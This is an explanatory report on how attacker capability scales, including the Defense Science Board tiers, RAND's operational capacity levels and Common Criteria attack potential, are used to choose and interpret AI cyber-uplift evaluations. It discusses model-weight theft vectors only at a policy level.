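# Threat Actor Capability Tiers and the Choice of Targets for AI Cyber Assessments

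## What is an attacker capability tier, and why would an AI tester need one?

An attacker capability tier is a rank on a scale that orders cyberattackers, or their attacks, by skill and resources. On most scales, a person working alone with tools that somebody else wrote ranks near the bottom. A state intelligence service with its own researchers, a large budget and years to spend on one target ranks at the top.

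Security planners use these scales to decide how much protection a system needs. In 2013 *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a Defense Science Board report to the US Department of Defense, judged that protecting every military system against the most advanced attackers was neither feasible nor affordable. It proposed minimum standards for all networks, to hold off low- and mid-tier attackers, and far more expensive protection for the nuclear force and a limited set of conventional weapons. To divide a budget this way, planners need to be able to distinguish between classes of attacker.

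People who test AI models for hacking ability have since borrowed the idea to work out whose attacks a new model might make easier.

### The tester's problem

A tester can measure a model's hacking ability by setting it thousands of tasks and counting how many it solves. The danger the model adds also depends on who would use it and what they could already do.

Suppose a software company announces a flaw in its web server and issues a patch, and a model is tested on writing a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, for use on servers whose owners have not yet installed the patch. The model's score is the same whoever the attacker is, but how much the attacker gains depends on what they could already do. A beginner who has never written an exploit could not do this alone, so the gain is large. A criminal group with a good programmer would have succeeded anyway and saves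 perhaps a few days. An intelligence service employs people who do this work routinely and may well have a better way in already, so it gains almost nothing.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that an expert needs only marginal help from a model, while a novice may depend on it for steps that an expert finds routine. Zhang therefore concludes that nobody can reliably interpret a test result without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind, and that laboratories cannot compare their results without a common way of describing that attacker.

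*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each attacker as standing on a ladder below a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible, and the rungs are resources such as expertise, money, infrastructure, access and staff. A state starts with most of its rungs in place, while a novice has very few. A model adds the same rungs to everyone's ladder, so whether an attacker can then reach the gate depends on which rungs were missing.

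The choice of attacker can also change the score itself. Testers often report a figure called pass@k, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (*p*), five attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 87%. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better matches the time and money an attacker can sustain. The answer depends on the attacker. Pass@5 is closer for someone with a small budget and one chance before the defenders notice, while pass@100 is closer for a patient group that can rehearse on its own copy of the target software.

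A test that names its attacker can still be unrealistic in other ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, warns that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into real attacks. Its example is that results from tests where the model reads a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

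### The basic terms

A threat actor is a person, group or state that carries out or plans cyberattacks. *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, a page by the US defence company Lockheed Martin, defines a threat as people with intent, opportunity and capability. A capability tier grades only capability. A student who hacks practice machines for fun belongs in the same tier as an equally skilled extortionist, and a state can be in the highest tier even if it has no wish to attack a given target. A risk estimate therefore also needs information about intent and opportunity.

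*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven stages, or phases, together called the kill chain: reconnaissance (researching the target), weaponization (packing an exploit together with remote-control software), delivery, exploitation, installation of a backdoor, command and control (opening a channel to the attacker's server), and actions on objectives, such as stealing data. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a more detailed list called ATT&CK, which groups attackers' methods by the goals they serve, called "tactics". The version for company networks has 15 tactics. Older documents give 14 because MITRE split defence evasion into two tactics in April 2026.

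The kill chain and ATT&CK divide an attack at different points, which matters when describing where an attacker's effort goes. Hutchins and his colleagues wrote for defenders who wanted to stop intruders early, so six of their seven phases come before the intruder uses the access. The seventh covers both moving between machines inside the network and the theft itself. ATT&CK has separate tactics for exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines, collecting data and carrying it out. An attacker who spends most of a budget on that work would seem, on the kill chain, to spend nearly all of it in one phase.

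Zhang points out that both lists record what attackers have been observed doing, whereas a tester has to think ahead about people who have not yet acted. Neither list describes who is attacking. Tiers do, so an analyst can combine tiers and phases in a grid. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did this in January 2024 in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The report's central table has three classes of attacker along the top, from highly capable states to novice criminals and hacktivists, and five kinds of activity down the side, from reconnaissance to exfiltration (carrying data out). Each of the fifteen cells holds a rating of how much AI would help.

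A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is one that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. Hutchins and colleagues were wary of the common focus on zero-days as the mark of a strong attacker. They describe a series of intrusion attempts in which the attackers had a zero-day from the start and still failed, because the defenders recognised other parts of the operation and blocked the delivery. On their account, an attacker has to get through every phase, so one working defence is enough to stop the attempt.

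An attacker's bottleneck is the phase that does most to prevent success or make it expensive. Help with any other phase may save time without changing the outcome. For the beginner in the example above, the bottleneck might be writing the exploit. It might equally be the next phase, since breaking into a server gains little for someone who doesn't know what to do there.

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's success, speed, cost or reach that comes from using an AI model. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

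uplift = result with the model − result with the tools the attacker already has

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes the usual way to measure uplift. Researchers divide volunteers into two groups, usually at random, give one group the model and the other something like a search engine, and compare their performance. Most of the difficulty comes from the second group, which sets the baseline. If one laboratory recruits computing students and another recruits people with no training, both may report "uplift" but mean quite different things by it. Zhang calls this "measuring a delta against a different zero". The baseline also changes over time, because the tools an attacker already has now include every earlier model on the market.

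Success rates alone can also hide uplift. If an intelligence service succeeds with or without the model, a pass-or-fail test shows no difference, even if the model halves the staff the service needs. CSIS therefore wants testers to record changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and the expertise an attack requires.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or further review. Some thresholds include an attacker tier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Amazon's threshold, which refers to "material uplift" for "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their use. To test whether a model has crossed this threshold, a tester must decide what such a person can do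 unaided. The tester must also decide how much uplift is material, because Amazon's framework doesn't define it.

### Four things that people call tiers

Writers on AI and hacking use "tier" and "level" for at least four kinds of ranking, often without saying which they mean.

Some scales rank attackers, and the best known is the Defense Science Board's, which has six tiers numbered I to VI. The rank applies to the group, so it carries over from one attack to the next.

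Other scales rank individual operations, so one group can appear at several levels. RAND, a US research institute, published five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, in its 2024 work on protecting AI models from theft. RAND places experienced hackers at OC1 when their attacks are completely untargeted, and capable groups at OC2 when the target is a low priority for them. Risk modellers find this convenient because they estimate harm one scenario at a time. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) labels a phishing scenario OC1 and an attack on large infrastructure OC4.

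Another kind of ranking grades the difficulty of the tasks that testers give a model. Many of these are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025), sorts such challenges into high school, collegiate and professional levels. A model that solves the professional set would not necessarily turn its user into a professional attacker. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these challenges give the model an explicit objective, while a real attacker works under ambiguous conditions, and that the model may have seen published solutions during training. Nor does completing a hard task show that an attacker is skilled, since a beginner can buy a ready-made exploit without being able to write one.

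Finally, some tiers rank defences. RAND pairs its operational levels, which rank attacks, with security levels, SL1 to SL5, which rank systems by the attacks they can likely stop. A system at SL3 should stop most OC3 operations, which include those by criminal syndicates and malicious insiders.

A tier number means little without the name of its scale. "Level 3" could refer to a group, an operation, a puzzle or a set of defenses, and Tier III on the Defense Science Board's scale has no fixed relation to OC3 on RAND's.

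### What a tester would want from a tier

The usefulness of tiers for choosing tests depends partly on whether an attacker's tier shows where that attacker's costs lie. A tier based on people and money does not reliably show this, because two groups with equal staff and equal budgets can work differently. One group might write its own malware and buy stolen passwords to get in, while the other rents its malware and pays people to trick employees over the phone. Both groups would be in the same tier, but a model that writes good malware would help only the first. A tester worried about criminal syndicates therefore can't rely on their tier to identify the phase on which they spend the most, test whether the model makes that phase cheaper, and leave much of the rest alone.

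The timing of the costs also matters. Malware is largely a fixed cost, which a group pays once and spreads over many attacks, while telephone calls are a marginal cost, paid again for each new victim. A model that removes a fixed cost lets new attackers in, whereas one that removes a marginal cost lets existing attackers do more. If groups within a tier differ this much in practice, a tester can use the tier to identify the attacker but must find out separately which phase to test.

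The other question is whether a test should measure uplift to only one tier. A trial needs particular volunteers with particular tools and a fixed amount of time, and these choices already assume a kind of attacker, so it seems better to choose one openly. But a model that does little for beginners might help experts a great deal, and a test built around beginners would miss that. The Frontier Model Forum lists as unresolved how to weigh uplift spread across a whole population of novices against uplift that lets a single actor carry out one very large attack. CSIS would avoid the choice by comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. That would mean recruiting or simulating eight groups, and intelligence services would have to be simulated because they do not volunteer for trials.

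## How do the Defense Science Board's six tiers and other older scales rank attackers?

In May 2011 William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, how the military could measure and improve its systems' ability to withstand a cyberattack. Three years earlier, an infected flash drive had compromised the department's classified networks. A task force of 24 members worked on the problem for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings. It searched government, industry and universities but found no measure that could directly determine or predict how secure a system was. The members did agree on six tiers for ranking the people who might attack a system. They based the tiers on expert judgement, illustrated with examples, and not on measurements of attackers.

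### Using, discovering and creating vulnerabilities

The Defense Science Board's scale has three classes of two tiers each. Attackers in Tiers I and II use known vulnerabilities. Those in Tiers III and IV have the money and expertise to discover new ones. Those in Tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities in otherwise well-protected systems, for example by tampering with a chip before the customer receives it.

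| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they can do | The Board's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who rely on others for code, delivery and planning | Run known exploits | Phishing: malicious code in an email from an unknown source |
| II | More experienced attackers | Write their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities | Spear-phishing: a malicious attachment that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
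| III | Skilled attackers who steal personal and corporate data to sell to other criminals | Find and use unknown malicious code, and hide software deep in an operating system | None |
| IV | Organised, well-funded criminal or state teams | Discover new vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them | Flame, a complex virus that came to light in 2012 |
| V | States | Plant flaws in commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery | Modified hardware inserted into a target system |
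| VI | States | Combine hacking with spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access, in many operations at once | Soviet implants in American typewriters |

In the typewriter operation, which the Americans called Project GUNMAN, Soviet agents replaced a bar inside IBM Selectric typewriters with an identical-looking device that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Sixteen bugged typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The implant used parts of the typewriter as its antenna and sent its data in short bursts to evade American detection equipment. The Americans learned of it only through a tip from a partner intelligence service. Even then, about 25 National Security Agency engineers spent several months on the search, working six days a week and using X-rays.

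The Soviets needed excellent electronics for this and unsupervised access to the typewriters, which they had at customs checkpoints. Software skills could not have put the bar into the machine. The Defense Science Board calls such operations "full spectrum" because the attacker draws on all of a state's military and intelligence capabilities.

The tiers are less clearly separated than the table suggests. In its text, the task force puts people who write tools for publicly known vulnerabilities in the middle class, but in its table it puts them in Tier II, at the top of the lowest class. The definition of Tier III includes a motive, selling stolen data, which has no bearing on capability. Tier IV differs from Tier III mainly in the size and organisation of its teams, so its individual members are not necessarily more skilled.

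The three classes also describe only the flaw an attacker uses to get in. A gang that persuades help-desk staff to reset passwords needs no software vulnerability, so it has no obvious place on the scale, no matter how much it steals.

### What the dollar figures measure

The task force drew the tiers as a pyramid whose width shows the number of attackers, from very many at the bottom to a few states at the top, including the United States, China and Russia. The pyramid also gives dollar figures, which reach billions for Tiers V and VI. The Defense Science Board defines these figures as the nominal investment an attacker needs to take part in a tier, so they are not the price of an attack.

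These are fixed costs, so a state that has spent billions of dollars and many years on its capabilities can still send a phishing email for almost nothing. Its more ambitious operations may also be costly, since the task force described breaking into a target by Tier VI methods as expensive and potentially slow. The pyramid doesn't show what either kind of operation costs. At the bottom of the scale, an attacker can start for about the price of a tool. The task force found attack toolkits on sale for $40 to $4,000 that let almost anyone exploit a known flaw the victim had not yet patched.

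A tool that halved the cost of each phishing campaign would therefore not change the pyramid's figures, but a tool that found zero-days on its own would lower the figure for Tier III.

### Why an attack may not reveal the attacker's tier

One of the Defense Science Board's three warnings about the higher tiers is that capable attackers use the simplest method that will work. A state with a stock of zero-days will usually try a known exploit first, because using a rare technique may expose it and because a simple attack is hard to pick out among the many that low-tier attackers make. A crude attack therefore shows only the minimum that the attacker can do.

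In military exercises of the time, the department's red teams, which played the attacker, invariably broke into its networks using the simple methods of Tiers I and II. The disruption was typically so great that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. An intelligence service attacking the same networks would have had little reason to use anything more advanced, so help with simple methods may be useful even to attackers in the top tiers.

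The task force also warned that a state may employ a criminal group or a company as a proxy, giving it access to capabilities above its own tier. It thought this especially likely in countries that separate the state from business less strictly than the United States does. A group's tier can therefore rise as soon as it finds a sponsor, even if its own skills haven't improved.

Low-tier attackers can also acquire sophisticated techniques without a sponsor, by picking up tools that others have developed and exposed. Hardware tampering, the Board's example for the top class, was by then routine among criminals who fitted altered card readers to cash machines. This was much easier than tampering with a product at the factory, because the criminals could walk up to the machines. An analyst who treated all hardware tampering as a sign of Tier V would have wrongly ranked them with the world's leading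 intelligence services.

Tiers V and VI differ largely in scale. An attacker with Tier VI methods and enough time could arguably penetrate almost any target, but each operation takes a great deal of money and people. A Tier VI state stands out because it can run many of these operations at the same time. An investigator looking at a single operation could easily miss this difference, and so could a tester who measures one attack at a time.

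### From tiers to policy

The task force ranked attackers to decide how to respond to them. It treated risk as a function of the threat, the system's vulnerabilities and the consequences of losing the system. It found no credible way to reduce any of the three to zero, and therefore recommended a different response to each class of attacker.

Good ordinary defences can stop attackers in Tiers I and II. These defences are not enough against attackers in Tiers III and IV, who find flaws that nobody has patched, so the military also needs plans for limiting the damage. A full defence against Tiers V and VI is impossible, and the Defense Science Board concluded that the United States must deter these attackers by being able to retaliate.

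The task force expected deterrence to keep working against the top tiers only because Tier V and VI capabilities belonged to a few states with much to lose, and because the United States was confident that it could identify who was behind an attack that threatened the country's existence. Deterrence fails in the lower tiers because terrorists and lone attackers may have little to lose, so the military has to block them.

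The task force estimated that better defences against the low and middle tiers would cost under $50 million a year. Protecting the nuclear force and selected conventional forces from the top tiers would cost more than $500 million a year. To keep that sum down, the task force suggested protecting only as many units as a mission needed, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds.

The weak point in this policy is its assumption that only states reach the top tiers. MITRE had a similar method called Cyber Prep, in which an organisation assesses the level of adversary it faces and prepares to match. Its highest level includes very capable insurgent and terrorist groups as well as national militaries. If such a group acquired Tier V abilities, the military could neither reliably block it nor count on deterring it. A state that acts through proxies is also harder to deter because it is harder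 to identify.

In *Defense Science Board Report on Advanced Cyber Threats*, an early response on the legal blog Lawfare, Rosenzweig (2013) picked out the tiers and their use in risk analysis as one of the report's notable longer-term recommendations. The military still had difficulty in 2017, when the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* warned that the threat to US critical infrastructure was outpacing efforts to reduce its vulnerabilities.

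### Scales that separate skill from resources

A single tier number can't distinguish a highly skilled attacker with no money from a well-funded one with no skill. Other scales deal with this in different ways.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2011), which the US standards institute wrote for organisations assessing their own risks, has five levels of adversary capability, from very low to very high. Each level combines expertise, resources and opportunities. An adversary at the lowest level has very little of any of these to support even one successful attack, while one at the highest can create its own opportunities and sustain many coordinated attacks. Assessors rate the adversary's intent and choice of targets separately. The levels are worded so loosely that two assessors can easily disagree about whether a group's resources are "moderate" or "significant". They can more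 easily check whether a group has ever discovered a vulnerability, which is the sort of evidence the Defense Science Board's classes require.

The IEC 62443 standards cover industrial control systems, such as those that run factories and power stations. They define four security levels by the attacker that each level should withstand:

- SL1 protects against casual or accidental misuse.
- SL2 protects against a deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
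- SL3 protects against sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation.
- SL4 keeps the sophisticated means and specific skills of SL3, but assumes extensive resources and high motivation.

These security levels differ from RAND's, although both use the abbreviation SL. The requirement for specific skills at SL3 is a useful addition, because someone who easily breaks into websites may never have seen an industrial pump's controller. But the standards combine motivation with ability, which leaves no clear place for a very skilled attacker who is only mildly motivated.

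STIX, a standard format for sharing information about threats between security teams, records an attacker's skill and resources in separate fields. *Threat Actor Sophistication*, a page of the STIX 2.0 specification, lists seven values for skill: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. A "strategic" attacker can influence supply chains to introduce vulnerabilities, the ability that defines Tier V on the Defense Science Board's scale. The fields are separate because an innovative attacker may have very little money, and one with minimal skill may be backed by an organised crime ring. A model that supplies expertise would probably help an unskilled member of a crime ring more than an innovator with little money.

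A scale from the Aerospace Corporation (2025), a US research organisation for space systems, shows the problem with mixing these qualities. It puts script kiddies, beginners who run other people's tools, in Tier I, small hacker teams in Tier III and insiders in Tier IV, although it rates insiders' skills from very low to very high. An employee with very little technical skill therefore ranks above a competent team of hackers. This order is defensible because insiders already have the access that hackers must work for, but it means that some steps in the ranking reflect skill and others reflect access.

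Aerospace Corporation's *Threat Levels to Space Systems* assesses each tier on seven separate abilities, including discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, defeating cryptography, gaining physical access and influencing people. A tester could learn more from these seven assessments than from the tier number, because they show which abilities an attacker lacks.

### Calculating a rank from points

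The Common Criteria are an international standard under which laboratories test and certify security products. The laboratories follow the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which contains something the other scales lack, a formula for turning several factors into one rank. The rank is called attack potential, and it measures the effort that an attack on a particular product requires. An evaluator scores the attack on five factors and adds up the points:

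attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge + access + equipment

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
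| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke types |

A total of 0 to 9 points counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High.

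Suppose an expert wants to break into a firewall through an undiscovered flaw. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit take seven weeks (7 points) and an expert's skill (6). The expert needs design documents that the manufacturer shares with partners under a confidentiality agreement, which count as restricted knowledge (3). Access adds no points, because the expert can buy the same model, study it undisturbed and then attack over the internet (0). The expert also needs an extensive set of purpose-written programs, which count as specialised equipment (4). The total is 20, so the attack rates as High.

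Suppose a new tool cuts the seven weeks to five days. Then suppose it also lets a proficient person do the expert's work. Finally, suppose someone publishes a finished exploit that a beginner can download and run in an afternoon.

| Factor | Expert without the tool | Expert with the tool | Proficient person with the tool | Beginner with the published exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
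| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Rating | High | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |

A firewall certified to resist attackers of Moderate potential can pass its evaluation despite the 20-point attack, because that attack is beyond what the certificate covers. Once the same attack scores 14 points, the firewall fails, even though it hasn't changed. The Common Criteria method allows for such shifts. When evaluators assess a product built from certified parts, they can normally skip vulnerabilities that were public at the time of the earlier evaluation, but they must look again if an attack has clearly become much easier, for instance because of new technology.

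The score can therefore express uplift as a number, here six points for the expert and three more for opening the work to less skilled people. This number needs careful handling because the points are conventions that, according to the method itself, are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Cutting a week's work to an afternoon lowers the score by one point, while cutting three months to two lowers it by three. The official worked example, in which an attacker guesses a user's numeric passcode, gives a score of 1 and calls this below Basic, although Basic begins at zero on the official table.

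The method also gives no points for motivation, though it lists motivation as part of attack potential. The stated reason is that motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack or a value for the target. A highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the missing expertise and equipment, so the score describes what an attack requires without indicating who will attempt it. In that respect it is closer to a ranking of operations, like RAND's, than to the Defense Science Board's ranking of groups.

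The five factors rate the whole attack at once, which is their main drawback for a tester who wants to know which phase is the bottleneck. If one step needs an expert for an hour and the rest needs a proficient person for two months, the evaluator normally records "expert" and "two months", the same as if the expert had worked throughout.

Specialists have adapted the method to particular products. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, separates the number of sample devices an attacker needs from the window of opportunity, whereas the general method scores the two together. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, is concerned with connected devices, where one successful attack may spread to many others. Its working group of attack experts notes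 that the scoring does not really account for attacks made up of several parts.

The version for smartcards partly separates the one-time effort of developing an attack from the effort of repeating it. Evaluators give one set of points for identifying an attack and another for exploiting it. According to GlobalPlatform, elapsed time alone can earn up to 6 points for identification and up to 10 for exploitation. An attack that took an expert four months to work out but takes a day to repeat on the next card would score high for identification and low for exploitation. The general method gives one total for both, so it would not distinguish this attack from one that takes four months every time.

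## How do RAND's operational capacity levels rank attacks?

RAND's five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, rank individual cyber operations by the people, time, money, infrastructure and access behind them. RAND introduced the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI companies can stop thieves from copying their models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

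RAND (2024) focused on model weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to abuse. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Weights this valuable could attract high-priority state operations, which discussions of commercial security often leave out, so the scale had to run from hobbyists to the most ambitious work of intelligence services. Several AI companies had also published safety policies that based safeguards on which attackers a model needed protection from, but they lacked concrete plans for the security measures. RAND wanted to give companies and governments a common vocabulary for those plans.

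AI testers who borrow the levels use them for a different purpose than RAND did. RAND assessed what it takes to steal an AI model's weights, and it left out methods that rarely play a part in such a theft, such as poisoning a model's training data. It didn't assess what it takes to extort a hospital or shut down a power station. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for example, still applies the levels to such attacks in its nine risk scenarios.

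### The five levels

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Existing infrastructure | Access and state support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2 | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None |
| OC3 (outsiders) | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | None |
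| OC3 (insiders) | An employee with much less expertise | Not given | Much less than the outsiders | Not given | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure built over decades | As for OC4, plus access built over decades |

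These figures are rough ceilings. For example, an operation belongs at OC2 if it is no more capable than one competent person with several weeks and $10,000. RAND also gives each level a title, such as "Amateur attempts" for OC1, but it treats the title only as an example of who might operate at that level, and the definition takes precedence if the two conflict.

RAND ranks operations rather than the actors behind them, so a tester who plans for "a state" has not yet chosen a level. According to RAND, the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A *Washington Post* article that RAND cites reported that US spy agencies carried out 231 operations in 2011. Most targets of even the strongest states will therefore never face an OC5 operation.

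The step from OC3 to OC4 also adds legal protection and the power to tap telephone networks, which money can't easily buy. A criminal group might use AI to do the work of 90 extra programmers and so match an OC4 operation in technical labour, but it would still lack that protection and power.

### Uneven steps between the levels

The maximum budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Labour rises at a different rate, which becomes clear if we divide each budget by the work it has to support:

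budget per person-year = total budget ÷ (number of people × years)

RAND gives a definite duration only for OC4. The table below uses assumed values of six months for "several months" at OC3 and three years for "years" at OC5.

| Level | Duration | Person-years | Maximum budget | Budget per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 (outsiders) | 6 months (assumed) | 5 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| OC4 | 1 year (RAND's figure) | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 |
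| OC5 | 3 years (assumed) | 3,000 | $1 billion | About $333,000 |

An OC4 operation uses twenty times the labour of an OC3 operation but only ten times the money, so its budget per person-year is half as large. OC4 has the lowest budget per person-year under each of the following assumptions about how long OC3 and OC5 operations last. OC3's budget is $400,000 per person-year if the operation lasts three months and about $133,000 if it lasts nine months. OC5's is $500,000 if the operation lasts two years and $200,000 if it lasts five years.

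States' ordinary operations may cost more than these budgets suggest. RAND doesn't specify whether the budgets include salaries, and an intelligence service already owns much of what a criminal group must buy, so its marginal cost, as RAND notes, is far below the full cost of the attack. The budgets matter most to attackers who have to buy their tools. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives a market price of $10,000 to $2.5 million for one zero-day. The cheapest would use up the whole budget of an OC2 operation, and the most expensive costs more than twice the budget of an OC3 operation.

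Because the levels are unevenly spaced, "uplift of one level" isn't a fixed amount. Suppose a model makes every dollar go ten times as far. On money alone, an attacker with $1,000 could do what used to take $10,000, the OC2 ceiling. An attacker with $10,000 could do what used to take $100,000, only a tenth of the OC3 ceiling. The model helps both equally, but a tester who counted levels would record uplift for the first attacker and might record none for the second.

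### How RAND scored 38 ways of stealing a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts: six government national security staff, six people from the information security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies, four former employees of such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From their suggestions and the published literature, RAND compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, which are ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, such as cracking a password or bribing an employee. RAND generally required evidence that a vector had succeeded in a real attack, but it also included some that several experts vouched for based on non-public knowledge, and some new ones that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

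The experts then estimated how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The experts assumed the victim was an average technology company with only commonly available security. If a vector defeats a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed the company had that defence.

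These are eight of the 38 vectors:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a known flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having zero-days available in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
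| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading data from signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The gap between levels depends heavily on the attack vector. An amateur already has roughly an even chance of success with unpatched flaws, and a state's chance is only two points higher. For a single zero-day, the largest jump is between OC2 and OC3. For getting an agent hired, there is no difference between levels until OC4. Testers can learn more from these rows than from the definitions about what separates a lone professional from a criminal syndicate.

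RAND reports that eight attack vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs to guard against them only if it expects states to attack. The full table has nine such rows, or eight without military takeover, which scores 1 even at OC4. The other eight are deliberate backdoors in security products, extracting a model by querying it, exploiting signals from equipment, getting past physical access controls, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-ins, planting an agent among job candidates, and pressuring the company through organisations with power over it. Most of these need people on site or influence over institutions, so better hacking skills alone would not let a criminal group use them.

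"Infeasible" is a strong word for a score that covers any chance of success up to 20%. RAND points out that each score describes one operation and that, as with pass@k, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is higher if many try. If twenty amateurs each have an independent 10% chance, this chance is about 88%. A vector that scores 1 for OC1 may still be a serious danger to a company that thousands of amateurs attack.

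The scores also mix ability with willingness. Experts had to consider whether an attacker who needed the attack to steal the weights would go ahead, given the cost and risk. A powerful state could presumably seize an office building by force much more often than the OC5 score of 20–40% suggests, and the low score probably reflects how rarely a state would choose to. This makes the scores a poor guide for a tester measuring uplift, who needs to assess capability alone. If a model made an attack harder to trace, the attacker might become more willing to try it, and the score would rise even though the attacker's skills hadn't changed.

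RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion. They aren't true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND encouraged the experts to focus on estimates they thought were wrong, and held workshops where they could argue about the scores in person. It overruled an expert only when the evidence directly contradicted the claim, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

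The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about spying, physical intrusion and attacks through suppliers, and were especially divided over signals emitted by equipment and large stocks of zero-days. Secrecy is one likely reason, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experts without access to secret information have to guess what such operations can do, and estimates based only on detected attacks would be too low. The scores for OC4 and OC5 therefore deserve less trust from testers.

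All the scores date from 2024. RAND marked seven vectors that it thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five specific to AI systems. It did not mark finding zero-days, but AI has since become much better at mathematics and programming, so a tester in late 2026 would have good reason to check that score first.

### Why criminals and insiders share OC3

RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure, and that it has reduced all of these to one scale to allow rough comparison. The scale is monotonic, meaning each level includes every capacity of the levels below it. This simplifies planning, because a company that can resist OC3 operations can also resist those at OC1 and OC2.

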